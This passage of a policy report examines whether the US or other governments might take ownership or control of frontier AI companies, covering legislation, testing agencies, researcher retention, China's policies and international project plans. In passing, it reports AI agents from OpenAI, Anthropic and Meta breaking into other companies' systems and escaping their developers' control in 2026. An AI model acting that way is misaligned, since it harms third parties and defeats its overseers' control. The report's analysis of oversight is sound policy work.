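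Companies that broke the bill's ban could lose their intellectual property and assets. The bill does not propose public ownership, but forfeited property normally goes to the government, so it could acquire an AI company's weights and chips without paying the owners. The new agency would then supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

Other proposals would make state control harder. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* urges Congress to reject federal stakes in AI companies and to clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers. A bill that the industry drafted in October could matter more. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says it would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic threat, Common Dreams reports. Bullock also says it is the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted.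 That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay of 30 November, which asked for a power to block models even without an imminent danger.

Like Sanders's shareholding plan, all of these bills will lapse on 3 January unless they pass first.

### Would the courts stop a president?

Judges would be more likely to stop a president from taking over a company without Congress's approval than from using milder measures. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic has survived in one appeals court, and the Fable 5 restriction ended before any judge had ruled on it. An official who expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to seek control through a temporary restriction or a purchasing rule instead of ownership.

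### What have voters been asked?

Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent said that AI was developing "too fast", according to Associated Press. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that in a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders cited polls in which 81 per cent said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI and 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their communities. Thayer mentions a September poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

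These results don't show whether voters want public ownership. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast could support inspections, a ban or a publicly owned company, or could distrust the government even more than the industry. A question about giving every American a share of AI profits, an idea Trump and Sanders both talk about, would probably get more support than one about letting the government run OpenAI, even if both described the same bill.

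Forecasts have a similar problem with definitions. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a government project and Alex Karp of Palantir expected nationalisation, but neither said exactly what would count. A large defence contract might satisfy Aschenbrenner's forecast, and a 5 per cent stake might satisfy Karp's. For others to check a forecast, it would need a rule, such as that the federal government must hold more than half the votes in at least one of five named companies on a given date. That rule would exclude a stake like the one in Intel and everything the government did to Anthropic in 2026.

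### Which crises could make ownership attractive?

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington towards fuller control: a dangerous new capability, a loss of visibility, military dependence and a shock from abroad. A catastrophe could also do so. Each would give officials an urgent need, but government ownership makes sense only if less drastic measures would not meet that need.

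Suppose a company announces a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Officials could prevent its release with a ban and protect the weights from theft with compulsory security standards. Ownership would become more attractive if they wanted to reserve the capability for the state. A company that could sell its best model only to the government might lose most of its business, so its investors would stop paying for new models and its owners would probably sue for compensation. Buying the company might then cost the government little more than restricting it.

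Loss of visibility means officials learn about a training run or a leap in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it for themselves. The obvious remedies are reporting duties and inspectors. Government ownership would not help much if the company's managers did not know what was happening either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, claims that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July. A government department that owned OpenAI would have depended on the same monitoring systems. Officials might still prefer ownership if a company had repeatedly lied to inspectors, but they could also prosecute or replace its managers.

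Military dependence is a stronger reason for nationalisation. If the armed forces relied on a single model for cyber operations or targeting, the government could not let its developer withdraw it during a war. Priority orders would probably keep an existing service running, but a president might not be able to make a company build a new product. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies would serve it. It could not exclude a sole supplier, so a merger of the leading AI companies would make military officials more interested in owning the merged company. But most American weapons come from private companies that depend on government contracts, and officials rarely try to buy those companies.

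A Chinese breakthrough would make officials want to go faster, but a takeover could cause months of confusion over pay, management and lawsuits. Subsidies, faster permits for power plants and an order directing chips to the strongest American company would all be quicker than a takeover. Officials would have a case for ownership only if they believed that only a merged project could catch up and that the companies would not merge on acceptable terms. Espionage might give them a better reason, and Aschenbrenner expected the discovery of Chinese spies to help bring the government in. A suspected Chinese espionage case involving Nvidia offers a rough test of his prediction, since Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models. Congress questioned the company's chief executive about the case in the first week of December, and Senator Elizabeth Warren responded by calling for laws to regulate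 the industry.

After a catastrophe, officials would need to shut down the dangerous system within hours, and could do so with an emergency order. The government might then take ownership if the company owed more in damages than it was worth, or if the public would no longer accept private control. Within about ten weeks of the September 2001 attacks, Congress made the federal government responsible for screening airline passengers, which private contractors had been doing, but it left the airlines in private hands. Congress might similarly put federal staff in charge of guarding model weights or testing models and leave the rest of the business alone. A catastrophe would also strengthen demand for a ban, and people who wanted the technology stopped would have little reason to support a government programme to continue it.

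A government is therefore most likely to pay for ownership if its military depends on one supplier or if a company collapses financially after a disaster. In most other cases, officials would need another reason, such as distrust of a company's managers or a wish to share its profits.

### The summer of 2026 as a test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Sanders's office, Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems that summer. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the open letter about the pressure to race. Congress passed no law in response, and the president responded mainly with an accord that the companies could ignore without legal penalty. A few years earlier, many analysts would have expected such events to lead to stronger government intervention.

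One reading is that the US government has very little desire to control AI development. Officials saw several companies lose control of their models within a few months and still preferred to rely on promises. On this view, only a disaster that killed many people would lead to nationalisation, and even that might not be enough.

The other reading is that the incidents did too little damage to be a proper test, and that politicians take time to react. Nobody is known to have died, and an election was approaching. Since then, a bill to ban superintelligence has gained sponsors, some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow development, and the party that wants more regulation has won Congress. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to frontier development, told the Associated Press that opposition to regulation would collapse suddenly once it began to weaken.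 He has an interest in saying so, but officials did drop settled positions quickly during Covid.

The government's only binding restriction on a frontier model, the June order, dealt with a danger that had not yet caused any known harm. The July attack on Hugging Face did real harm but led only to a voluntary accord. This doesn't fit the assumption, shared by both readings, that a bigger scare brings a stronger response. In June officials could use an export law because they feared foreign users. In July American software had escaped from an American company, and no law allowed officials to intervene as quickly. If that explains the difference, the powers Congress grants in 2027 will affect the response to the next incident at least as much as its severity does.

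## Could a government run frontier AI development?

The US government could take custody of a frontier model fairly quickly, but for now it could not produce the next one without the company's staff and suppliers. Its main civilian office for testing such models receives $10 million a year and cannot make anyone act on its findings. Officials could avoid some of these problems by hiring a company to run a state-owned programme. Automated research might one day reduce the need for staff, but it would leave fewer people to object if the project did something wrong.

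### Who in the government can judge a model?

Before restricting or seizing a model, officials would need to know what it can do, whether its safeguards work and whether other models can do the same things. The civilian office for such questions is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and before that the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

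The Center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan. The British equivalent has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $10 million every 80 minutes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

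The Center has good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But it has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, and the head of NIST has been filling in. A government that distrusts people who have worked for frontier companies rules out most people who know how to build a frontier model.

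Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the Center. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the June restriction took the model offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, David Sacks and several business leaders.

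By November the Center's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will tone down findings the industry dislikes. Others think the Center could gain influence and money. Events in June lend this second view some support, because the Center was further from the president then and its test results had little influence.

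Senior authority is now concentrated in Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force. In late November he also became acting national cyber director while remaining Director of National Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He can call on the National Security Agency for advice, but he will have little time to study models himself.

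Congress may strengthen the Center. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would make it permanent and give it $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the Center license private auditors. Developers would have to use one of these auditors but could ignore its advice.

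### What do officials learn before a release?

Government testers learn mostly what the companies choose to show them. By May, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to voluntary testing, although the Commerce Department soon took down a web page about the last three agreements without explaining why. The June executive order offers another route, which lasts 30 days and includes classified tests. A month may be long enough to check a finished model for known dangers, but testers would learn much less about how the company trained it, or about a stronger model that the company is still using only internally.

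The British testers appear to get more from their access. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American Center, Transformer reports. The Center may have found flaws that the companies did not publish, but outsiders have little to judge it by. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, though apparently not completely, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

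Testing is also harder now that models act as agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way, so testers have to examine every step. There is still no standard way to do this, even for a task this simple.

A team that can measure a model's hacking ability doesn't thereby know how to train a better model. Officials who wanted to run a frontier company would need both skills, and almost everyone who knows how to train better models works in the industry.

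### What would the state be taking over?

The model weights would be the easiest asset to acquire and the quickest to lose value. jhallard estimates that privately held models would overtake a model the government obtained within three months. Within a year, it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists could run at home. The weights might be enough for a government that wanted one particular capability, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, but one that wanted to stay ahead would need the whole organisation.

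The computers belong largely to other companies. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and some of them sell competing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready.

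By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spending a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Zvi's earlier estimate, roughly $800 billion, was a little low. A government that seized Anthropic would have to honour these commitments, renegotiate them, or seize the data centres too and compensate their owners. Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its costs are fixed, so if customers left after a takeover, taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall. The US government also could not use American law to requisition the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced chips.

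Customers provide an AI company with revenue, and also with questions, complaints and corrections that help it train its next model. A secret project that served only the government would lose much of that feedback.

Training methods are even harder to take over, because many exist only in researchers' habits and judgement. jhallard describes researchers choosing settings by instinct, trusting that a trend will continue at a larger scale, and getting excellent results that nobody can explain. Officials could seize every file and still not know which experiments to try next. Experienced teams can also fail. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed".

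jhallard's best evidence that money can't quickly buy this knowledge is Meta. It hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but when he wrote in early 2026 it had not caught up with the leaders. The knowledge can move with the right group of people, though. Senior employees who left OpenAI together founded Anthropic, and within a few years it was competing with their old employer.

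### Would the researchers stay?

In December 2025 the Center advertised for an AI research scientist at a salary of $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. A researcher who earned $10 million a year at a frontier company would take a pay cut of at least 98 per cent to take the job. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told Congress that the people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come for "tours of duty", which might work for testing but would suit a multi-year research programme less well.

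The government could afford to pay more. If 300 essential researchers each received $10 million a year (invented figures), the total would be $3 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic will soon owe SpaceXAI every month. One obstacle is civil-service pay rules. The other is political, because members of Congress would have to defend salaries about 50 times the top of the advertised range.

Even generous pay might not keep everyone, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. jhallard says that a surprising number of core researchers already have fortunes of $10 million or more and care mainly about the mission, their reputation and interesting problems. He expects senior safety researchers to be the first to leave a coerced company, because they have the strongest convictions and can afford to give up their shares. If a government took over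 a company to make its AI safer, the first people to leave could therefore be those it most needed.

Security clearance requirements would exclude other people who wanted to stay. Under a 1995 executive order, normally only US citizens can access classified information, although an agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to a particular project. Naturalised citizens are eligible, but investigators look at foreign relatives and financial interests, and checks often take months. In the meantime, colleagues who used to share everything would have to work in separate groups.

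The government has already faced this problem with Anthropic's foreign employees, whom it exempted from its June order within two weeks. A state project could keep most of its research unclassified and restrict only the weights and military work. That would retain more staff but give spies more to steal. The Manhattan Project trusted refugees from enemy countries with its secrets during a world war, so a frightened government may be willing to relax its rules.

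### Hiring a company to run it

A state can own a programme without employing the people who do the work. The US Energy Department owns its national laboratories but pays contractors, usually companies or universities, to run nearly all of them, much as the atomic programme did in the 1940s. For AI, the arrangement might work like this:

1. Congress provides the money, and an agency owns the weights and either owns or rents the chips.
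2. The agency sets the goals, the security rules and the limits on what the project may train.
3. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic hires the researchers, manages them and receives a fee.
4. Government experts check the work, and the agency can choose another contractor when the contract ends.

Under this arrangement, the state would own the results and pay the company to provide management and staff. In the defence-contractor future that The Cairo Review expects, by contrast, the laboratories would stay in private hands.

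The biggest advantage of using contractors is that they can set their own pay. Federal law caps how much of an employee's salary they can charge to most government contracts at well under $1 million, but agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. Researchers could also keep the same managers and perhaps the same offices. When a national laboratory changes contractor, most of the staff usually stay and work for the new one.

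But the agency would still need people who could judge whether the contractor was right when it said that a training run was safe, or that it needed another $20 billion of chips. The Center could not do that at its present size. A contractor that also sold its own models would be tempted to save its best ideas for them, and one that disliked the government's plans could decline to renew the contract.

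### Does seizure destroy what it seizes?

jhallard argues that a government could win every confrontation with a frontier company and end up with one that is no longer at the frontier. In his scenario, officials force the company to retrain a model against its will. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four essential people leave within a month, and their teams need reorganising. Investors notice and value the company less, so it struggles to raise money for the computing it has already ordered. The government guarantees its debts and demands board seats and more classified work in return. Development slows further, employees' shares lose value, and customers move to competitors.

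He presents this as a simplified thought experiment, and events in 2026 support only part of it. Anthropic faced a threat of compulsion, a Pentagon ban and an order that took its newest models offline. Its revenue still rose by 47 per cent in the third quarter, and investors then bought a record share offering. The financial part of the spiral therefore doesn't start as easily as he suggests. However, Anthropic was never forced to retrain a model, so its experience is little evidence of how researchers would react to that.

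The scenario also depends on researchers and customers having somewhere else to go. If the government seized one company, they could move to a domestic competitor. If it took over all the leading American companies at once, researchers could still retire, move abroad or start again outside AI, but probably fewer would leave. The government would avoid a rush to domestic competitors, but it would have no alternative if its own project went wrong.

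Whether the damage matters depends on the purpose of the takeover. An official who wants the best cyber weapons can't accept a slow and demoralised laboratory, but one who wants AI development to slow down might gladly accept it, as long as the work did not continue elsewhere.

### Could AI replace the people who leave?

Supporters of a takeover have a reply that did not exist in 1917 or 1942. If AI systems can do AI research, a government that seized the weights and the chips could continue the research even if the engineers resigned. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of automation, which the company calls "closing the loop", the core of its business plan. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research.

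When Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, CBS News noted that AI could not yet improve itself without people. The best outside measurement is METR's November estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of development.

Taken at face value, METR's figures mean that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen by about 20%. But people were still choosing problems and checking results, and the figures don't show how fast the models would progress without them.

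Even if AI automated most of the work, the project might still depend on its staff. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work almost instantly, and people need ten days for the rest. If half of them resign, the remaining work takes 20 days, so the whole project runs at half its former speed. The state could tolerate resignations only if replacements could easily learn the remaining tasks, or if AI could do those too.

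The people who remained would also have more to check. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models which build other models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends increasing human oversight as automated research speeds up, which would be difficult for a project that had just lost its safety researchers.

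So the reply is weak if the takeover happens in 2026 or 2027, but it gets stronger as the models improve. Better models could eventually allow a government to ignore its researchers' objections, which would create a different problem.

### Who would be left to object?

Employees restrain a frontier company partly because it can't work without them. They can refuse a task, resign or tell outsiders what they have seen. Even one employee can have an effect. Associated Press reports that President Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. Staff on a classified project could still refuse or resign, but they might go to prison for telling a journalist why.

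Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal channels to make up for some of this. A worker who thought the project was becoming dangerous could file a dissent that managers had to resolve, not just record, and a representative could argue the case so that the worker stayed anonymous. She suggests protecting workers who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, a lower standard than the "substantial and specific danger" that existing law requires. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, an intelligence system that in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

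All of these channels depend on people using them, so the protection they offer weakens quickly as a workforce shrinks. If each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting an abuse, the chance of at least one report is 95 per cent with 300 employees and about 10 per cent with ten. If the project's leaders had picked those ten for loyalty, a report would be even less likely.

Developers could train the AI systems doing the research to report abuse, but the project's leaders would control that training and could remove it. That control would add to the concentration of power that critics of a single project already fear. Congress could require the project to keep a minimum number of human researchers with access to its records, and give outside inspectors the same access. Those rules would slow the project somewhat, and a government that had taken over AI development to go faster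 would soon want to relax them.

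## What would China and other governments do?

China's government already has so much control over its AI companies in practice that it would gain little by seizing them. Britain, the European Union, India and the Gulf states have talent, money or laws that affect AI, but none of them can decide what a leading company trains. The effects abroad of an American takeover would therefore depend mainly on how Beijing responded and whether foreign customers stayed.

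### How Beijing steers companies it doesn't own

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their service could influence public opinion. In practice this is a licence, so officials can veto a release. The rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

Officials can also influence companies through the Communist Party, because Chinese law requires companies to let the party organise inside them. The Cairo Review lists other methods, including cybersecurity reviews, data rules and "administrative guidance", which is official advice that is risky for a company to ignore.

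Computing power gives the state more influence over training. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and the state is building its own computing capacity. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in this capacity, and the current five-year plan covers government purchases and leasing of computing power. A laboratory that rents chips from a state-owned company, or sells its models to one, has good reason to follow the government's priorities. Officials also influence which chips companies use. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

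The Chinese state sometimes buys a small stake that comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, also gave a state investor special rights when it first raised outside money in 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that only a state-backed AI fund could invest directly and keep its voting rights. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes.

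Investors in the funding round put in about $7.4 billion for no more than 15 per cent of DeepSeek in total, so the fund probably can't outvote Liang. But the fund has a formal say that even Tencent, one of the biggest outside investors, lacks. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that state-backed institutions also joined a second round of nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-controlled, among the investors.

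### The Manus case and the travel bans

In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a Singapore company with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent. China's commerce ministry opened a review. Officials told the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, that they could not leave China until the review ended, according to Antena 3's *China le interzice fondatorilor Manus să părăsească țara*.

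In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* reports. Beijing stopped the sale even though Manus was based in another country and Beijing owned none of it. By August Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

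The decision also affected companies that were not involved. Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026) mentions a billionaire founder who responded by strictly separating his Chinese and American operations.

Even before new exit rules took effect on 15 September, Chinese authorities had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, for fear that Western companies would hire them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Officials can now bar citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator says the measures target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. But The National Law Review's *China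 Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* warns that an engineer might get no notice of a ban, and that the regulation doesn't specify how long a ban on export-control grounds can last.

### Why not simply take over?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing steers its AI companies instead of seizing them because seizure would damage what makes them useful. Chinese laboratories depend on customers, open research communities, and young engineers who want high pay and interesting work. Government plans emphasise better pay for researchers and easier movement between companies and institutes, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy. Officials would have little reason to make these promises if they thought they could get good research by ordering it.

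An engineer under an exit ban can't leave China to join an American company, so Beijing would lose fewer people in a takeover than it would have a few years ago. But engineers could still move to another employer or do the minimum, and Chinese researchers already working abroad would have another reason to stay there.

China also has less need to take over its AI companies for military reasons. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that these companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American agencies already use models from several American companies. The lack of evidence may partly reflect how little information about the Chinese armed forces is public.

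It names five developments that could push Beijing further:

1. The state comes to depend on one laboratory or model, and the company resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A model contributes to a serious cyber attack, a biological threat or political unrest.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten the supply of chips.
4. An American or allied company crosses a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
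5. Leading Chinese laboratories escape state control of computing by using foreign data centres or foreign capital.

The fourth is the one American companies could bring about by themselves, perhaps just by announcing that their AI had begun to improve itself. Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to try tighter licences, compulsory government access and partnerships with state-owned companies first. The government would take ownership only if these failed, or if a company became both essential and unmanageable.

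### Governments without a frontier company of their own

Much of Google DeepMind, including its headquarters, is in Britain, but its parent company is American. Parliament could pass a law to nationalise the British subsidiary. The government would then own offices and employment contracts, while Google would keep its chips and could hold copies of the weights elsewhere. Nor could Britain use its power to block foreign takeovers on security grounds, because Google bought DeepMind in 2014, years before that power existed. Kalash notes that Britain treats data centres as critical national infrastructure. This status helps to protect the buildings but gives officials no say over the models inside them.

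The European Union is helping to pay for public computing centres called AI factories and for much larger gigafactories. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund is less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on computing. The programme may help European developers train good models, but renting out chips doesn't give a government control over companies that have their own.

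European law gives officials more influence than the computing programme does. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, and can fine the developer for refusing. The company could lose sales in a large market, but it could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere.

India subsidises computing power for domestic developers and is reportedly interested in taking a small stake in one of them, the AI company Sarvam. As Kalash points out, such a stake would establish the principle that a company which uses public computing power owes the public some equity. But Sarvam is not at the frontier, so even full ownership would not give India control of frontier development.

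Gulf states have used their sovereign wealth to buy stakes in the leading AI companies. Abu Dhabi's technology fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. These are minority holdings, and American export licences limit what the Gulf states can do with the advanced chips in their own data centres. Abu Dhabi also funds a research institute that trains the Falcon models. This is fully state-owned AI development, but the models are well behind the leading ones.

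Only the United States and China have companies near the frontier and enough power over them to direct their work. Other governments can refuse to buy a model, tax it or withhold something its developer needs. The Netherlands is unusually well placed to withhold something, because every producer of the most advanced chips depends on machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

### Would Beijing match an American takeover?

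A government can take control of AI for safety reasons and still alarm its rivals, who can't easily tell a safety programme from a weapons programme. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit military use of AI. Similarly, American analysts often treat China's state steering of AI as nationalisation in all but name.

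The best evidence that China would respond in kind comes from the summer of 2026. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. By early July, China's commerce ministry had spent about a month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) and Mint. Officials asked whether the limits should cover unreleased models and those with downloadable weights. They also worried that Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in software that China relies on. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, describes such limits as mirroring Washington's.

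But Beijing had its own reasons to tighten control, and it began before the American restriction. It blocked the Manus sale in April and was reportedly keeping engineers in the country by May. The discussions also don't seem to have led to a general ban on open models, since Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of flagship models in November. The episode shows that China may copy an American restriction, but it is much weaker evidence on whether China would answer a full American takeover by merging its own laboratories.

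Chris Lehane of OpenAI has proposed an international body for AI that could include China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Cairo Review supports the idea but expects talks between the US and China to produce only narrow agreements, for example on reporting incidents. Even a narrow agreement could help Beijing distinguish an emergency shutdown from the start of a military project.

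### Would foreign customers leave?

The American government could cut off a foreign business that builds its products on an American model, as it did in June. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not face that risk, so The Cairo Review predicts that American intervention will make Chinese open models more attractive.

The prediction is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Chinese models would be gaining customers anyway because they are cheap. The Decoder calculates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about 11 times less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the text a user sends and 35 times less for the text the model produces. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing quickly after the restriction, so customers did not leave in large numbers, though some foreign ones may have left while American business grew. Figures for foreign use of each model before and after June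 would test the prediction better than total revenue does.

A permanent takeover would be a bigger shock than a short restriction. But a bank in Brazil that stopped trusting American models would not necessarily trust China more, especially if Beijing also limited access to Chinese models. Those limits could stop the bank from getting the next Chinese model, but the one it had already downloaded would keep working.

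### Two plans for sharing control

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies build frontier AI together, in partnership with private companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further, proposing that other countries get formal votes. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

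| | US-led allied partnership | International AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and private companies | Nine founding countries; others, including China, may join |
| Ownership | Governments and companies share the cost; no fixed shares | US 52%, other founders 15%, countries that follow the rules 10%, later buyers 23% |
| Voting | The US government decides after consulting the others | A simple majority for most decisions; for major ones, two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
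| Data centres | In the United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Security | American security agencies protect the site and vet staff | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights and has access to kill switches |
| Main objection | Allies would pay without getting a vote | The United States could refuse these limits, or break them later |

Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot project and add a larger computing cluster every year or two if it went well. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private companies could still train models on older chips, so the partnership would concentrate frontier development without banning anyone from it.

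Under Belfield's plan, allies would contribute money, researchers, electricity and their part of the chip supply chain. In return they would get access to the models, a right to be consulted, and the option to withdraw if they disliked the results. Belfield doubts that Washington would accept being outvoted. He also notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An ally that left after the partnership had trained its best model would lose access to that model, and could retaliate mainly by withholding future supplies. Belfield rates his plan above a purely private or national project for safety and the prospects of peace, but thinks it is the least feasible of the three.

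Forethought's plan would let the United States win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the vote and the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 68 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself. It would then need the other founders' support only because of the separate approval rule, but the draft treaty attached to the plan includes only the two-thirds test.

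Members would stop frontier training outside the project unless the project permitted it. Other countries that did the same would get cheap access to its models and a share of its profits, while countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join but would not be a founder, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier. China would still have to give up independent frontier development in return for a minority vote in a project with an American majority, which Chinese analysts would probably see as containment.

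Forethought tentatively prefers this project to the feasible alternatives, though it judged in an earlier note that merging Western AI projects would probably be harmful. One reason for its preference is that several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the AI. Its main doubts are that the project might be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

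The United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. But that is also when an American president would have the strongest reason to keep the technology. Half the data centres would be on American soil, where officials could try to disable the foreign kill switches. If the weights stayed encrypted, engineers there could start training a replacement.
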